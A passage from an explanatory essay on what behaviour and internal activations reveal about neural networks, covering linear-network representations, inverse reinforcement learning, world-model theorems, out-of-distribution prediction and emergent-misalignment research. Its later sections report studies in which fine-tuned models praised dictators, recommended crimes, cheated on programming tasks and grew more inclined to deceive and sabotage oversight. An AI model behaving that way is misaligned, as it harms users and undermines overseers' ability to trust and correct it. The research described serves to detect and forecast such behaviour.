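| Minimum representation-norm | The size of the hidden activations and output weights | Yes | Noise in the weights |
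| Minimum weight-norm | The size of all the weights | Yes | Noise in the inputs, and also in the weights if the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally |

The first two classes allow almost any hidden representation. Braun and colleagues showed this with a task about 16 items in a hierarchy, where a pea, for example, is a living thing, a plant and a vegetable. They found weights that solved the task and produced hidden activations that, displayed together, formed a picture of an elephant. In the last two classes, the training data determine how similar any two hidden vectors are, so the hidden representation can vary only by rotation or reflection. For the minimum representation-norm solutions, items closer together in the hierarchy had more similar hidden vectors. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific.

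The example with the cat and the truck shows why noise in the inputs does not help tell the two networks apart. The input passes through the combined matrix W₂W₁, which is the same in both networks, so the noise affects their outputs equally. Noise in the weights affects each layer separately. Braun and colleagues show that, with suitably scaled noise, the extra error depends on the sum of the squared hidden activations and squared output weights. This sum is 4 in the original network and about 12.4 in the changed one, so a small amount of weight noise adds about three times as much error to the changed network. No choice of Q can bring the sum below 4, and every choice that keeps it at 4 leaves the two hidden vectors at right angles.

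Braun and colleagues prove that a linear network can have the lowest possible error on new data, including data from a different distribution, even when its representations do not reflect the task. In these networks at least, out-of-distribution tests provide evidence about behaviour but very little about the hidden layer.

Nonlinear networks have some of the same freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then adjusted it until its activations on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image. This result is weaker than the linear one, because the probabilities behind those predictions could change. The researchers could also make the hidden similarities stop reflecting the task while keeping every output exactly the same, for example by adding units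 with no outgoing weights. Networks expanded with extra or rescaled units generally lost accuracy faster when the weights were noisy. By the definition used here, a unit with no outgoing weights represents nothing, since no later computation uses it, but a measure of similarity between whole layers would still include it.

### Whether training supplies the missing assumptions

Behaviour is much better evidence about internals if we also know that a network is as small as possible, has the smallest weights that produce its behaviour, or behaves almost the same when noise is added to its weights. For the two-weight networks in the previous section, the table shows only that w₁ and w₂ multiply to 1. If we also know that the sum of their squares is as small as possible, both must be 1 or both must be −1.

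Training encourages small weights to some extent. Developers often add a penalty on the squares of the weights, and gradient descent from small initial weights tends to find solutions with small weights even without this penalty. The digit network started from small weights and had task-specific representations before Braun and colleagues altered it. However, their proofs establish which solutions exist, but not which of them a training method would reach.

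Small weights do not guarantee a minimal network either. A ReLU unit with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1 can be split into two units whose four weights are all about 0.707. The output and the sum of squares stay the same, so the penalty does not favour either version. This duplication is harmless, since the two copies carry the same information.

The best evidence on minimal size comes from training a network to compute parity. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a hidden vector, on every string of up to ten symbols. The trained network computed parity correctly for strings of up to 10,000 symbols. At each stage of training, they also extracted a finite machine from the network by treating each distinct hidden vector as a state. The network first learned nearly one state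 per training string. Then many of the states merged, and the network began to give correct answers on much longer strings.

All 103,460 pairs of hidden vectors that merged belonged to strings that require the same outputs whatever symbols follow, which is how the theorem about minimal machines groups strings. But the final machine still had far more than two states, so van Rossem and Saxe had to run a standard reduction algorithm on it to get the two-state parity checker. They attribute the extra states to the training dynamics, under which the hidden vectors for short strings may never merge. States also merged only if there was enough training data and the initial weights were small enough. Otherwise the network still fitted its training strings but did no better than guessing on strings of 100 symbols.

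Training therefore supplied part of the assumption, and only under the right conditions. The results were similar for other tasks that a finite-state machine can solve, but less clear for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. When van Rossem and Saxe trained a small transformer on modular subtraction, they found merging in its attention patterns, which control how it combines information from different positions, but not in its hidden layer.

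Wider networks may vary less in their internal representations. In experiments by Nielsen and colleagues on a simple artificial task, networks that differed only in their random seed had more similar final-layer vectors as width increased from 16 to 256 units. These experiments don't show whether large models trained separately also converge.

In Braun and colleagues' linear networks, the solutions with the smallest weights discard any information about the inputs that the task does not need. But a language model learns to predict text on almost every subject, including what people believe and how they deceive one another. Very little information is irrelevant to that task, so even if training removed everything irrelevant, that would rule out very little about what the model represents.

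## Whether goals and beliefs can be inferred from behaviour

If a network's behaviour revealed its goals and beliefs, alignment researchers could manage without knowing its weights or hidden vectors. People infer one another's goals and beliefs without looking at neurons. Three theorems show how far an observer can do the same with an artificial agent. The theorems differ in what they assume the observer already knows about the agent, which largely determines what the observer can infer.

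### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out an agent's reward from its choices. Most of these methods assume that the agent chooses well, or at least that its mistakes are random. People make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores every action in every state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything about how well or badly the agent pursues its reward, including its biases. The agent's policy is then

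π = p(R)

Suppose an observer knows an agent's policy π and its environment perfectly, and so can already predict every action. The problem is to recover the agent's reward function R and the planner p that turns R into π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. They do this by letting p be the planner that ignores its reward function and always produces π.

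Imagine an agent that chooses between coffee and tea every morning and always picks coffee. Three explanations of this kind are available for any policy whatever, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

| Planner | Reward | What this implies about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: picks coffee whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It wants nothing |
| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for coffee, 0 for tea | It wants coffee and never makes a mistake |
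| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for coffee, 0 for tea | It hates coffee and always makes the worst choice |

The greedy explanation looks sensible here only because coffee is a sensible thing to want. If the agent also spilled its coffee every Friday, the same method would add a reward for spilling coffee on Fridays.

When several explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Adding a few instructions to apply the planner to the reward makes such a program produce the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But a few instructions, such as "reward whatever this program does", also turn the shortest program for the policy into one of the degenerate explanations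 in the table. The degenerate explanations are therefore almost as short as any explanation can be.

The correct explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which of the agent's choices are mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a degenerate explanation adds 100 bits to the description of the policy and the correct one adds 10,000. A prior that halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit would favour the degenerate one by a factor of 2⁹⁹⁰⁰.

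Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part as a conjecture, with informal evidence. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include the correct sizes of a great many such effects.

A firmer result concerns opposite preferences. A few extra instructions can reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner pursue the reverse of whatever reward it receives, which leaves the policy unchanged. So even if the correct explanation were the simplest, an explanation with exactly the opposite preferences would be nearly as simple. Both arguments assume a reasonable programming language, since a language could always be designed to express any chosen explanation in one symbol.

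Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions. No amount of observed behaviour can supply these assumptions about what agents are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that they share some of these assumptions. Anyone who takes Dennett's intentional stance also makes a normative assumption, that the agent acts rationally.

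The choice between these explanations matters even to someone who only wants to predict behaviour. They all predict the same actions now, but their predictions differ if the planner changes and the reward does not. If the coffee drinker became perfectly rational overnight, it would pick coffee the next morning according to the greedy explanation and tea according to the anti-greedy one. Similarly, if an upgrade improved an AI system's planning without changing its goal, a developer who had attributed the wrong goal to it could be badly surprised by what it did.

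### Whether looking inside would help

Different internal processes can produce the same outputs, so an agent's internals contain evidence that its behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand in which two opposite goals lead to the same action. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will.

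Suppose Alice is a computer program. She might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. Anyone who can read the program can apparently tell what she wants. An observer could also watch her play other hands, but Armstrong and Mindermann think that interpreting such evidence already relies on many normative assumptions.

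Reading the program works only if the variable called "chance of winning" actually estimates the chance of winning, and a neural network's activations are not labelled. Suppose a researcher finds an activation that is high when Alice has strong cards, and she calls whenever it is high. The activation might estimate her chance of winning, if she wants money, or her chance of losing, if she wants to lose and has the ranking of hands backwards. The researcher could check how the rest of the network uses the activation, for example to predict who will collect the pot. If it leads to correct predictions that Alice will win, the second interpretation becomes very implausible.

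With white-box access, researchers therefore have to work out what the agent's internal states mean instead of how rational it is. This is still progress, because they can test the meaning of an internal state in more ways than they can test an agent's rationality from its choices alone.

### Inferring goals from a rational agent

If the observer can assume that the agent is rational, far fewer goals fit its behaviour, though there is still more than one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the remaining freedom for an agent that is more likely to choose better actions, in an environment the observer understands. If a reward r fits the agent's behaviour, so does

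r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)]

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The discount factor β is a number below 1 that reduces the value of later rewards, E is an average over possible next states, and Φ can be any bounded function of the state. The formula subtracts an amount at each step and adds it back at the next, so over a whole plan only the value of Φ at the starting state is left. That value is the same for every plan, so the agent ranks its plans as before.

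A reward function that favours whatever the agent does can fit the behaviour of even a rational agent. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that using the logarithms of an agent's choice probabilities as rewards reproduces its behaviour exactly. If an agent picks coffee 90 per cent of the time and tea 10 per cent, these rewards are about −0.11 for coffee and −2.30 for tea. Armstrong and Mindermann note that an observer could remove this ambiguity by watching a rational agent in enough different environments, but that this may not work if the observer does not know how rational the agent is.

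The assumption of rationality is good enough for some purposes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Most travellers presumably know roughly which routes suit them, but the assumption is much less safe for an agent that is still learning and makes poor choices at first. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer can reliably infer such an agent's preferences under some conditions, and that no guarantee is possible under others.

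### Inferring a world model from an agent with known goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the agent's goals and works out what it must have learned about its environment. The observer can give the agent many different goals, and the agent pursues them competently. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of δ at depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

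The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state and eventually get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities in the environment never change. The observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

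| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.002 |

Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have learned a fairly accurate model if it can pursue very long goals. But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the model's error can be twice that probability, so the theorem doesn't show whether the agent knows that the event can happen.

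The observer gets these estimates by giving the agent either-or goals, which work like bets. Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes, but the observer does not know this. The observer tells the robot either to turn left and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most r times, or to turn right and then push ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than r times. The robot cannot change how often the door opens, so it should choose the option that is more likely to succeed.

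With r = 6, the door will open more than six times with probability 0.65, so a perfectly competent robot turns right. With r = 7, it will open at most seven times with probability 0.62, so the robot turns left. The observer can infer from this switch that the median number of openings is seven, so the door opens on about 65 to 74 per cent of pushes. With more pushes, the observer could narrow this range. A less competent robot might switch a little early or late, which would make the estimate less accurate.

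This method does not work for myopic agents, which pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of even a perfect myopic agent gives no information about the value of P. To open the door with its next action, the robot only needs to know that pushing works better than pulling, so it would push whether the chances of success were 70 and 20 per cent or 7 and 2 per cent.

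Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents that failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and to agents that choose partly at random, if the latter's failure rate is below one half.

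Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem shows that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. The observer worked out the door's probability by comparing the robot's choices for different values of r. The observer would have reached the same estimate from a lookup machine like Block's that stored "right" for r = 6 and "left" for r = 7. Richens and colleagues argue that the activations must encode the world model, because they determine the policy. This doesn't seem to follow, because the policy covers every goal, while the activations on each occasion only have to determine one choice. No single pattern of activations therefore has to represent the door's probability.

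The method also recovers the true probabilities, so it cannot reveal an agent's false beliefs. Richens and colleagues offer a version that can. It uses the same procedure to recover the agent's own world model, but the observer has to assume that the agent acts rationally on its beliefs, meaning nearly as well as possible according to that model, rather than that it succeeds in the real environment.

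### Two world models that fit the same record

An observer who knows an agent's goal and has watched it in one environment may still be unable to predict its choices in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to give patients the best chance of recovery. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which has two levels, and on hidden factors that divide patients into five equally common types. The AI is grounded, meaning its beliefs about what happens after each treatment are correct for the environment where it was observed.

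Doctors then start giving patients a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The AI might believe either of two causal models, A and B. The table shows whether each type of patient recovers with treatment 0 and with treatment 1:

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Without the drug, both models | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | No / yes | No / yes | No / yes |
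| 2 | Level 0 | No / yes | No / no | Yes / no |
| 3 | Level 0 | Yes / no | No / yes | Yes / no |
| 4 | Level 1 | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | Yes / yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | No / no | No / yes | Yes / no |
| Share who recover | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Without the drug, the two models agree about every patient, and the AI chooses treatment 1 whichever model it believes. With the drug, it chooses treatment 1 if it believes model A and treatment 0 if it believes model B. The models disagree only about patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure the drug changes. Nobody has seen how these patients respond at level 1.

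Estimating probabilities from the AI's choices, as Richens and colleagues do, would not distinguish the two models, because both give the same probabilities for what follows each treatment in the original environment. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs more causal knowledge to adapt to a changed environment than to pursue new goals in the same one.

Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions in the new environment, because in every model that fits the record, some alternative is better. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. With two treatments, the two definitions are equivalent. The medical AI meets neither, because the observer can infer from the record only that the AI takes the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 to be between −0.4 and 0.8. The advantage is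 −0.4 in model B and 0.6 in model A.

The width of this range depends on how common the new condition was before. Here it is 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2, because 40 per cent of patients already had blood pressure at level 1. If 90 per cent had, the width would be 0.2, and the observer would have a much better chance of ruling out a treatment. Records from several environments can also narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, cannot rule out any decision.

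These calculations assume that the AI's goal is recovery as the researchers measure it, but the AI may have learned a proxy instead. Suppose that at least 90 per cent of patients who recover by the researchers' measure also recover by the AI's. The observer can then be sure only that the advantage of treatment 1 is at least −0.64, rather than −0.4. If the observer has no idea how the two measures are related, this lower bound falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and the observer can learn nothing from the record about what the AI will do.

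### Why goals and beliefs have to be inferred separately

| | What the observer knows | What the observer assumes about the agent | What the observer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Mindermann | The whole policy and the environment | Nothing about its rationality | Nothing about its goal |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The policy and the environment | It chooses well or nearly well, with correct beliefs | Its goal, up to rewards that fit equally well |
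| Richens and colleagues | The policy for many known goals | It pursues those goals competently | The probabilities in its environment |
| Bellot and colleagues | Choices and results in one or more environments | It maximises a known measure and has correct beliefs about those environments | A range for its preferences in a changed environment |

An agent's choice depends on what it wants, what it believes and how well it acts on both. An observer can infer its beliefs from its behaviour if they know its goals, or its goals if they can assume that it is rational and well informed. Otherwise, the observer can always fit different beliefs to the same behaviour by changing the supposed goal. For example, the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin may have wanted to go right. Or it may have wanted the coin but mistaken the one it passed for something else, because it had learned that coins are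 always beside the end wall.

Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms of rationality, those preferences determine both a utility function and a set of probabilities, which can be read as the agent's goals and beliefs. But Richens and colleagues point out that this requires the agent's ranking of all its options, whereas a policy reveals only the option the agent ranks first, and that most current AI systems do not satisfy the axioms. They add that an observer may be able to fit beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts purely at random, so a good fit does not show that the agent has learned anything about the world.

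### Measuring goal-directedness from both sides

Evidence from inside an agent might reveal its beliefs directly, so the observer would have less to assume. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such evidence in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model read a text map of a grid showing the walls, its own position and a goal square, and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to maze-like.

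On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of the model's moves were the best available, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, nor did swapping the start and the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. But it also picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs on grids with no door, and 75 per cent of its mistakes there were moves towards the key. Behaviour alone cannot show whether the model had some desire for keys or falsely believed it would need one. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

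They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A nonlinear probe correctly identified the contents of roughly 70 per cent of squares. The decoded maps were blurred, but on average they placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. They then worked out the best moves on these maps, and found that 57.9 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

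This is a plausible explanation, but the figure is hard to interpret. The model has only four moves, and two or more are often equally good, so an inaccurate map will make some bad moves look right by chance. Overall, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were right on the decoded maps, compared with about 87 per cent on the real grids. The decoded maps scored higher than the real grids when the researchers allowed several likely positions for the agent and the goal, but this also lets more moves count as right.

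Another probe gave some evidence of planning. Applied before the model began to reason, it predicted the model's next five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. After the model had reasoned, the probe was better at predicting the next move but worse at predicting five in a row.

The evidence is weakest on whether the model uses the information in the decoded maps. In preliminary interventions, Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those it produced for a grid where the agent or goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at the part of the prompt that described the grid or just before the model gave its move. Changing a single layer at the kind of position used to decode the maps had no effect. The probes may therefore have found information that the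 model did not use at that point. If so, the decoded maps would be a poor guide to the beliefs behind its mistakes.

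## Predicting behaviour on new inputs from learned features

Researchers who can decode a map from a model's activations may still be unable to predict what the model will do on new inputs. To support the case for a representation-level theory, they would have to predict this better than someone who knew only the model's past behaviour.

### Equal test scores and different shortcuts

Even a lot of past behaviour can be a poor guide to behaviour on new inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, every copy got between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent right. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.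 Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer and the random grouping of their training examples. Some copies learned to use grammar. Others relied on something closer to checking whether the two sentences contained the same words. This shortcut feature usually gives the right answer on familiar inputs, much as going right did in CoinRun.

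The weights contained information about how the copies would generalise that the standard test did not reveal. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja et al., 2022) examined which copies lay in the same basin, a region of weight settings within which one can move from copy to copy without the loss rising much. Grouping the copies by basin gave essentially the same two groups as grouping them by how they handled word order. Someone who had tested a few copies from each basin could therefore have predicted how the rest would generalise. However, the basins did not reveal what the shortcut was, and a short test with swapped sentences would have separated the copies just as well.

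### Checking whether a model uses its usual mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, made forecasts from particular mechanisms. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, on five tasks:

- finding the name that is not repeated in a sentence
- judging whether a price lies between two others
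- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects
- obeying an instruction to pretend to know nothing about Harry Potter

For each task, they chose two changes that made the model less accurate but should not affect the right answer, such as adding typos or using a different currency symbol. They then tried to predict which of the model's answers would be wrong.

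Their method starts with a hypothesis about how the model does the task. For prices, earlier interpretability research had proposed that a model makes two comparisons, one with the lower limit and one with the upper, and answers yes if the price passes both. To find where the model stores the result of the first comparison, the researchers run it on two prompts. One asks whether a $5 item costs between $3 and $8, and the other whether it costs between $6 and $9. They then copy part of the activations from the second run into the first:

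r(new) = r(first) + M[r(second) − r(first)]

Here r is the vector of activations at one place in the network, and M is a matrix that picks out a few directions. If those directions carry the first comparison, the model should now answer no to a question whose correct answer is yes. Gradient descent adjusts M until the answers change as the hypothesis predicts over many such pairs. Because this is an intervention, it shows that the model uses the information, which an ordinary probe cannot.

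Huang and colleagues then use the directions in a method they call counterfactual simulation. Suppose they ask the model which country Kyoto is in, using an unfamiliar prompt format, and it outputs "Japan". They take the activations that should encode the country and copy them into several familiar prompts about other cities. If the model now outputs "Japan" for those prompts too, it probably reached its original answer by the usual mechanism, and the method predicts that the answer is right. If not, the answer probably came from a different mechanism and is more likely to be wrong. The researchers can make this prediction without knowing the right answer.

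They compared the method with two others. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probabilities it gave to the tokens in its answer, and the table below shows the best of four versions. The other is an ordinary probe, trained on right and wrong answers to predict correctness from the activations at the end of the prompt. The scores are AUC-ROC values, which give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

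| Task and setting | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, usual format | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Prices, different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, usual format | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Names, written in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| MMLU, usual format | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| MMLU, with a misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

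Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings, and Huang and colleagues report that it beat earlier methods by 13.84 per cent on average. The ordinary probe did very well on prices in dollars but not much better than guessing when the currency symbol changed, presumably because it had learned a shortcut of its own.

Confidence became less useful as the model made more mistakes. In one version of the city task, the prompt began with two worked examples about cities in the same country. When the examples used Vietnamese cities, the model was almost as accurate as usual, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. When they used cities in Suriname, the model was much less accurate, and the score for confidence fell to 0.74 while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

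The method has less of an advantage when researchers know little about the mechanism. On ordinary MMLU questions it did slightly worse than confidence. A question about international law has little in common with one about abstract algebra, so the researchers could use only the mechanism for choosing among the options. The method also requires knowing how to read the model's answer. With the changed currency symbol, a simpler version that compared the opening tokens of the output without picking out the yes or no scored only 0.624.

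These results are good evidence that knowing a mechanism can improve predictions out of distribution, but alignment researchers would usually need a different kind of prediction. Counterfactual simulation requires the model's activations on the input in question, so it assesses an answer the model has already given. It also works by detecting departures from the usual mechanism, and misaligned behaviour need not involve one. The CoinRun agent, for example, presumably used its normal mechanism when it ran past the coin. The experiment also does not settle whether a forecaster with activations would beat one with only a behavioural record, because none of the rival methods learned from the text of earlier prompts which kinds of question the model gets wrong.

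### Emergent misalignment and persona features

Developers would also like to predict how new training data will change a model. Emergent misalignment is a hard test because the change is much broader than the data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

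Researchers found all this with behavioural tests alone. They then examined the model's internals to explain why training on code changed its answers to unrelated questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a few active features from a very large set, here 2.1 million. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, added each to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and kept the ten with the strongest effect. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

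The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice strengthens its tendency to imitate villains, because villains are more likely to write such things, and the model then imitates them on other subjects too.

This explanation suggests that the feature could serve as an early warning, and Wang and colleagues tested this idea on mixtures of good and bad data. The model started giving misaligned answers when a quarter of the health advice examples were bad, or three quarters of the code examples. But the toxic persona feature was clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

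The warning came before the behavioural test detected anything, but not before training. Wang and colleagues had also chosen the feature by studying models they knew to be misaligned. It is hard to say what the feature predicted in the model trained with 5 per cent wrong examples, because that model may have been harmless, and the models that later misbehaved were trained on mixtures with more wrong examples. Anyone who read the training data could have given the same warning, since one example in twenty was wrong.

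Another of their experiments is more persuasive. They trained a model to cheat on programming problems, and it scored zero on the same misalignment test even though the toxic persona feature had become more active. Other tests showed that the model had also become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. A wider range of behavioural tests would have revealed the problem without the feature, but the feature's increased activity gave researchers a reason to run those tests.

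### Persona vectors and forecasts before training

In work published with Anthropic in 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed using persona vectors to screen data before training on it. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character trait, such as being evil or flattering people. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), finding the vector requires only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The model produces some responses that show the trait and some that do not, and the vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations.

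To score a training example, Chen and colleagues compare the answer in the data with the answer the model would have given anyway:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, x is the question, y is the answer in the training data, y′ is the model's own answer, and a stands for the model's activations. Suppose an answer in the data measures 5 along the vector for evil and the model's own answer measures 2. The score is 3, so training on the example should make the model more evil. If the model's own answer also measured 5, the score would be zero, so training on the example should not make the model more evil.

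In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) retested this score on two small language models. They mixed harmless examples with equal numbers of bad ones, removed the highest-scoring examples, and retrained the models, which made them substantially less evil or flattering. In many settings, the score worked about as well as influence functions, an established method that uses gradients to estimate each example's effect. It took 142 seconds per 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161. Their own method, which combines persona vectors with gradients, worked best but was as slow as influence functions. All the methods compared used activations or gradients, so the experiment does not show that persona vectors are better than a careful reader at spotting bad medical advice.

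*From Data to Behavior* and *Alignment Forecasting* come closer to a comparison with text alone, but their results support different conclusions. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) used a model's activations to predict unintended effects of training data that contained no obvious sign of them. Two text-only methods, one based on keywords and the other on meaning, predicted no risk. In one test, the forecast from activations had the right direction but was much too low, at 23.2 per cent compared with an actual rate of 63.4 per cent after fine-tuning.

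A text-based method can do better than a filter, though. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts, without access to the model's activations, whether a dataset will cause broad misalignment. Its forecasts were better than chance and every baseline in its tests. Those tests covered only fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples. Many of the models were proprietary, so the researchers could not run activation-based methods on them for comparison.

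### Data that look equally harmless

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers to harmless questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They sorted the answers into five levels, from slightly wrong to absurd. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent at the lowest level to over 60 per cent at the highest.

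Persona vectors would have given a useful warning here. Before any fine-tuning, datasets with worse answers scored higher on the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. But the text alone gave the same ranking, because the researchers had used another language model to sort the answers by how wrong they were. The probability that the original model gave to the wrong answers, compared with the right ones, also predicted later misalignment well. The correlation was stronger than 0.8 in every subject on one of the two sets of test questions, and stronger than 0.7 on the other. These probabilities are outputs, so a purely behavioural measurement could forecast the effect of the training data.

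Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then made the task harder with 12 facts about news events. For each fact, they made two datasets that taught the same false version of it. In one, the answers came from a model instructed to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. In the other, the model's instructions described a world where the false version was true. The researchers removed the instructions before fine-tuning. For 11 of the 12 facts, the dataset of bare assertions caused more misalignment than the one with a coherent story.

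None of the screening methods predicted this difference. Llama Guard, a safety filter, flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any of these datasets, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.2 per cent, although both caught most of the examples in openly harmful data. A simple classifier based on word counts could distinguish the two kinds of dataset but not identify which was more dangerous. The persona vectors gave both kinds higher scores than matching true data on traits such as dishonesty, so they detected that the data were false. But the scores for the two kinds were similar, so the vectors did not predict how the model would react to each.

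After fine-tuning, the researchers used a probe to measure how much more strongly each model still internally represented the original fact as true than the false one. All the models trained on bare assertions now stated the false version, but those that still represented the original fact as true were the most misaligned. Excluding one outlier, a fact about Pluto, the probe's measurement had a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment on one set of test questions.

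This is strong evidence that models which give the same answer about a fact can differ internally in a way that matters for their behaviour elsewhere. However, the probe can only be used once the fine-tuned model exists, and by then researchers can ask it the test questions instead of forecasting its answers. Behavioural tests also partly revealed the internal difference. In the experiments with wrong answers, fine-tuned models that wrote a wrong answer often still gave the right one a higher probability in a multiple-choice question.

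### Replications with weaker forecasts

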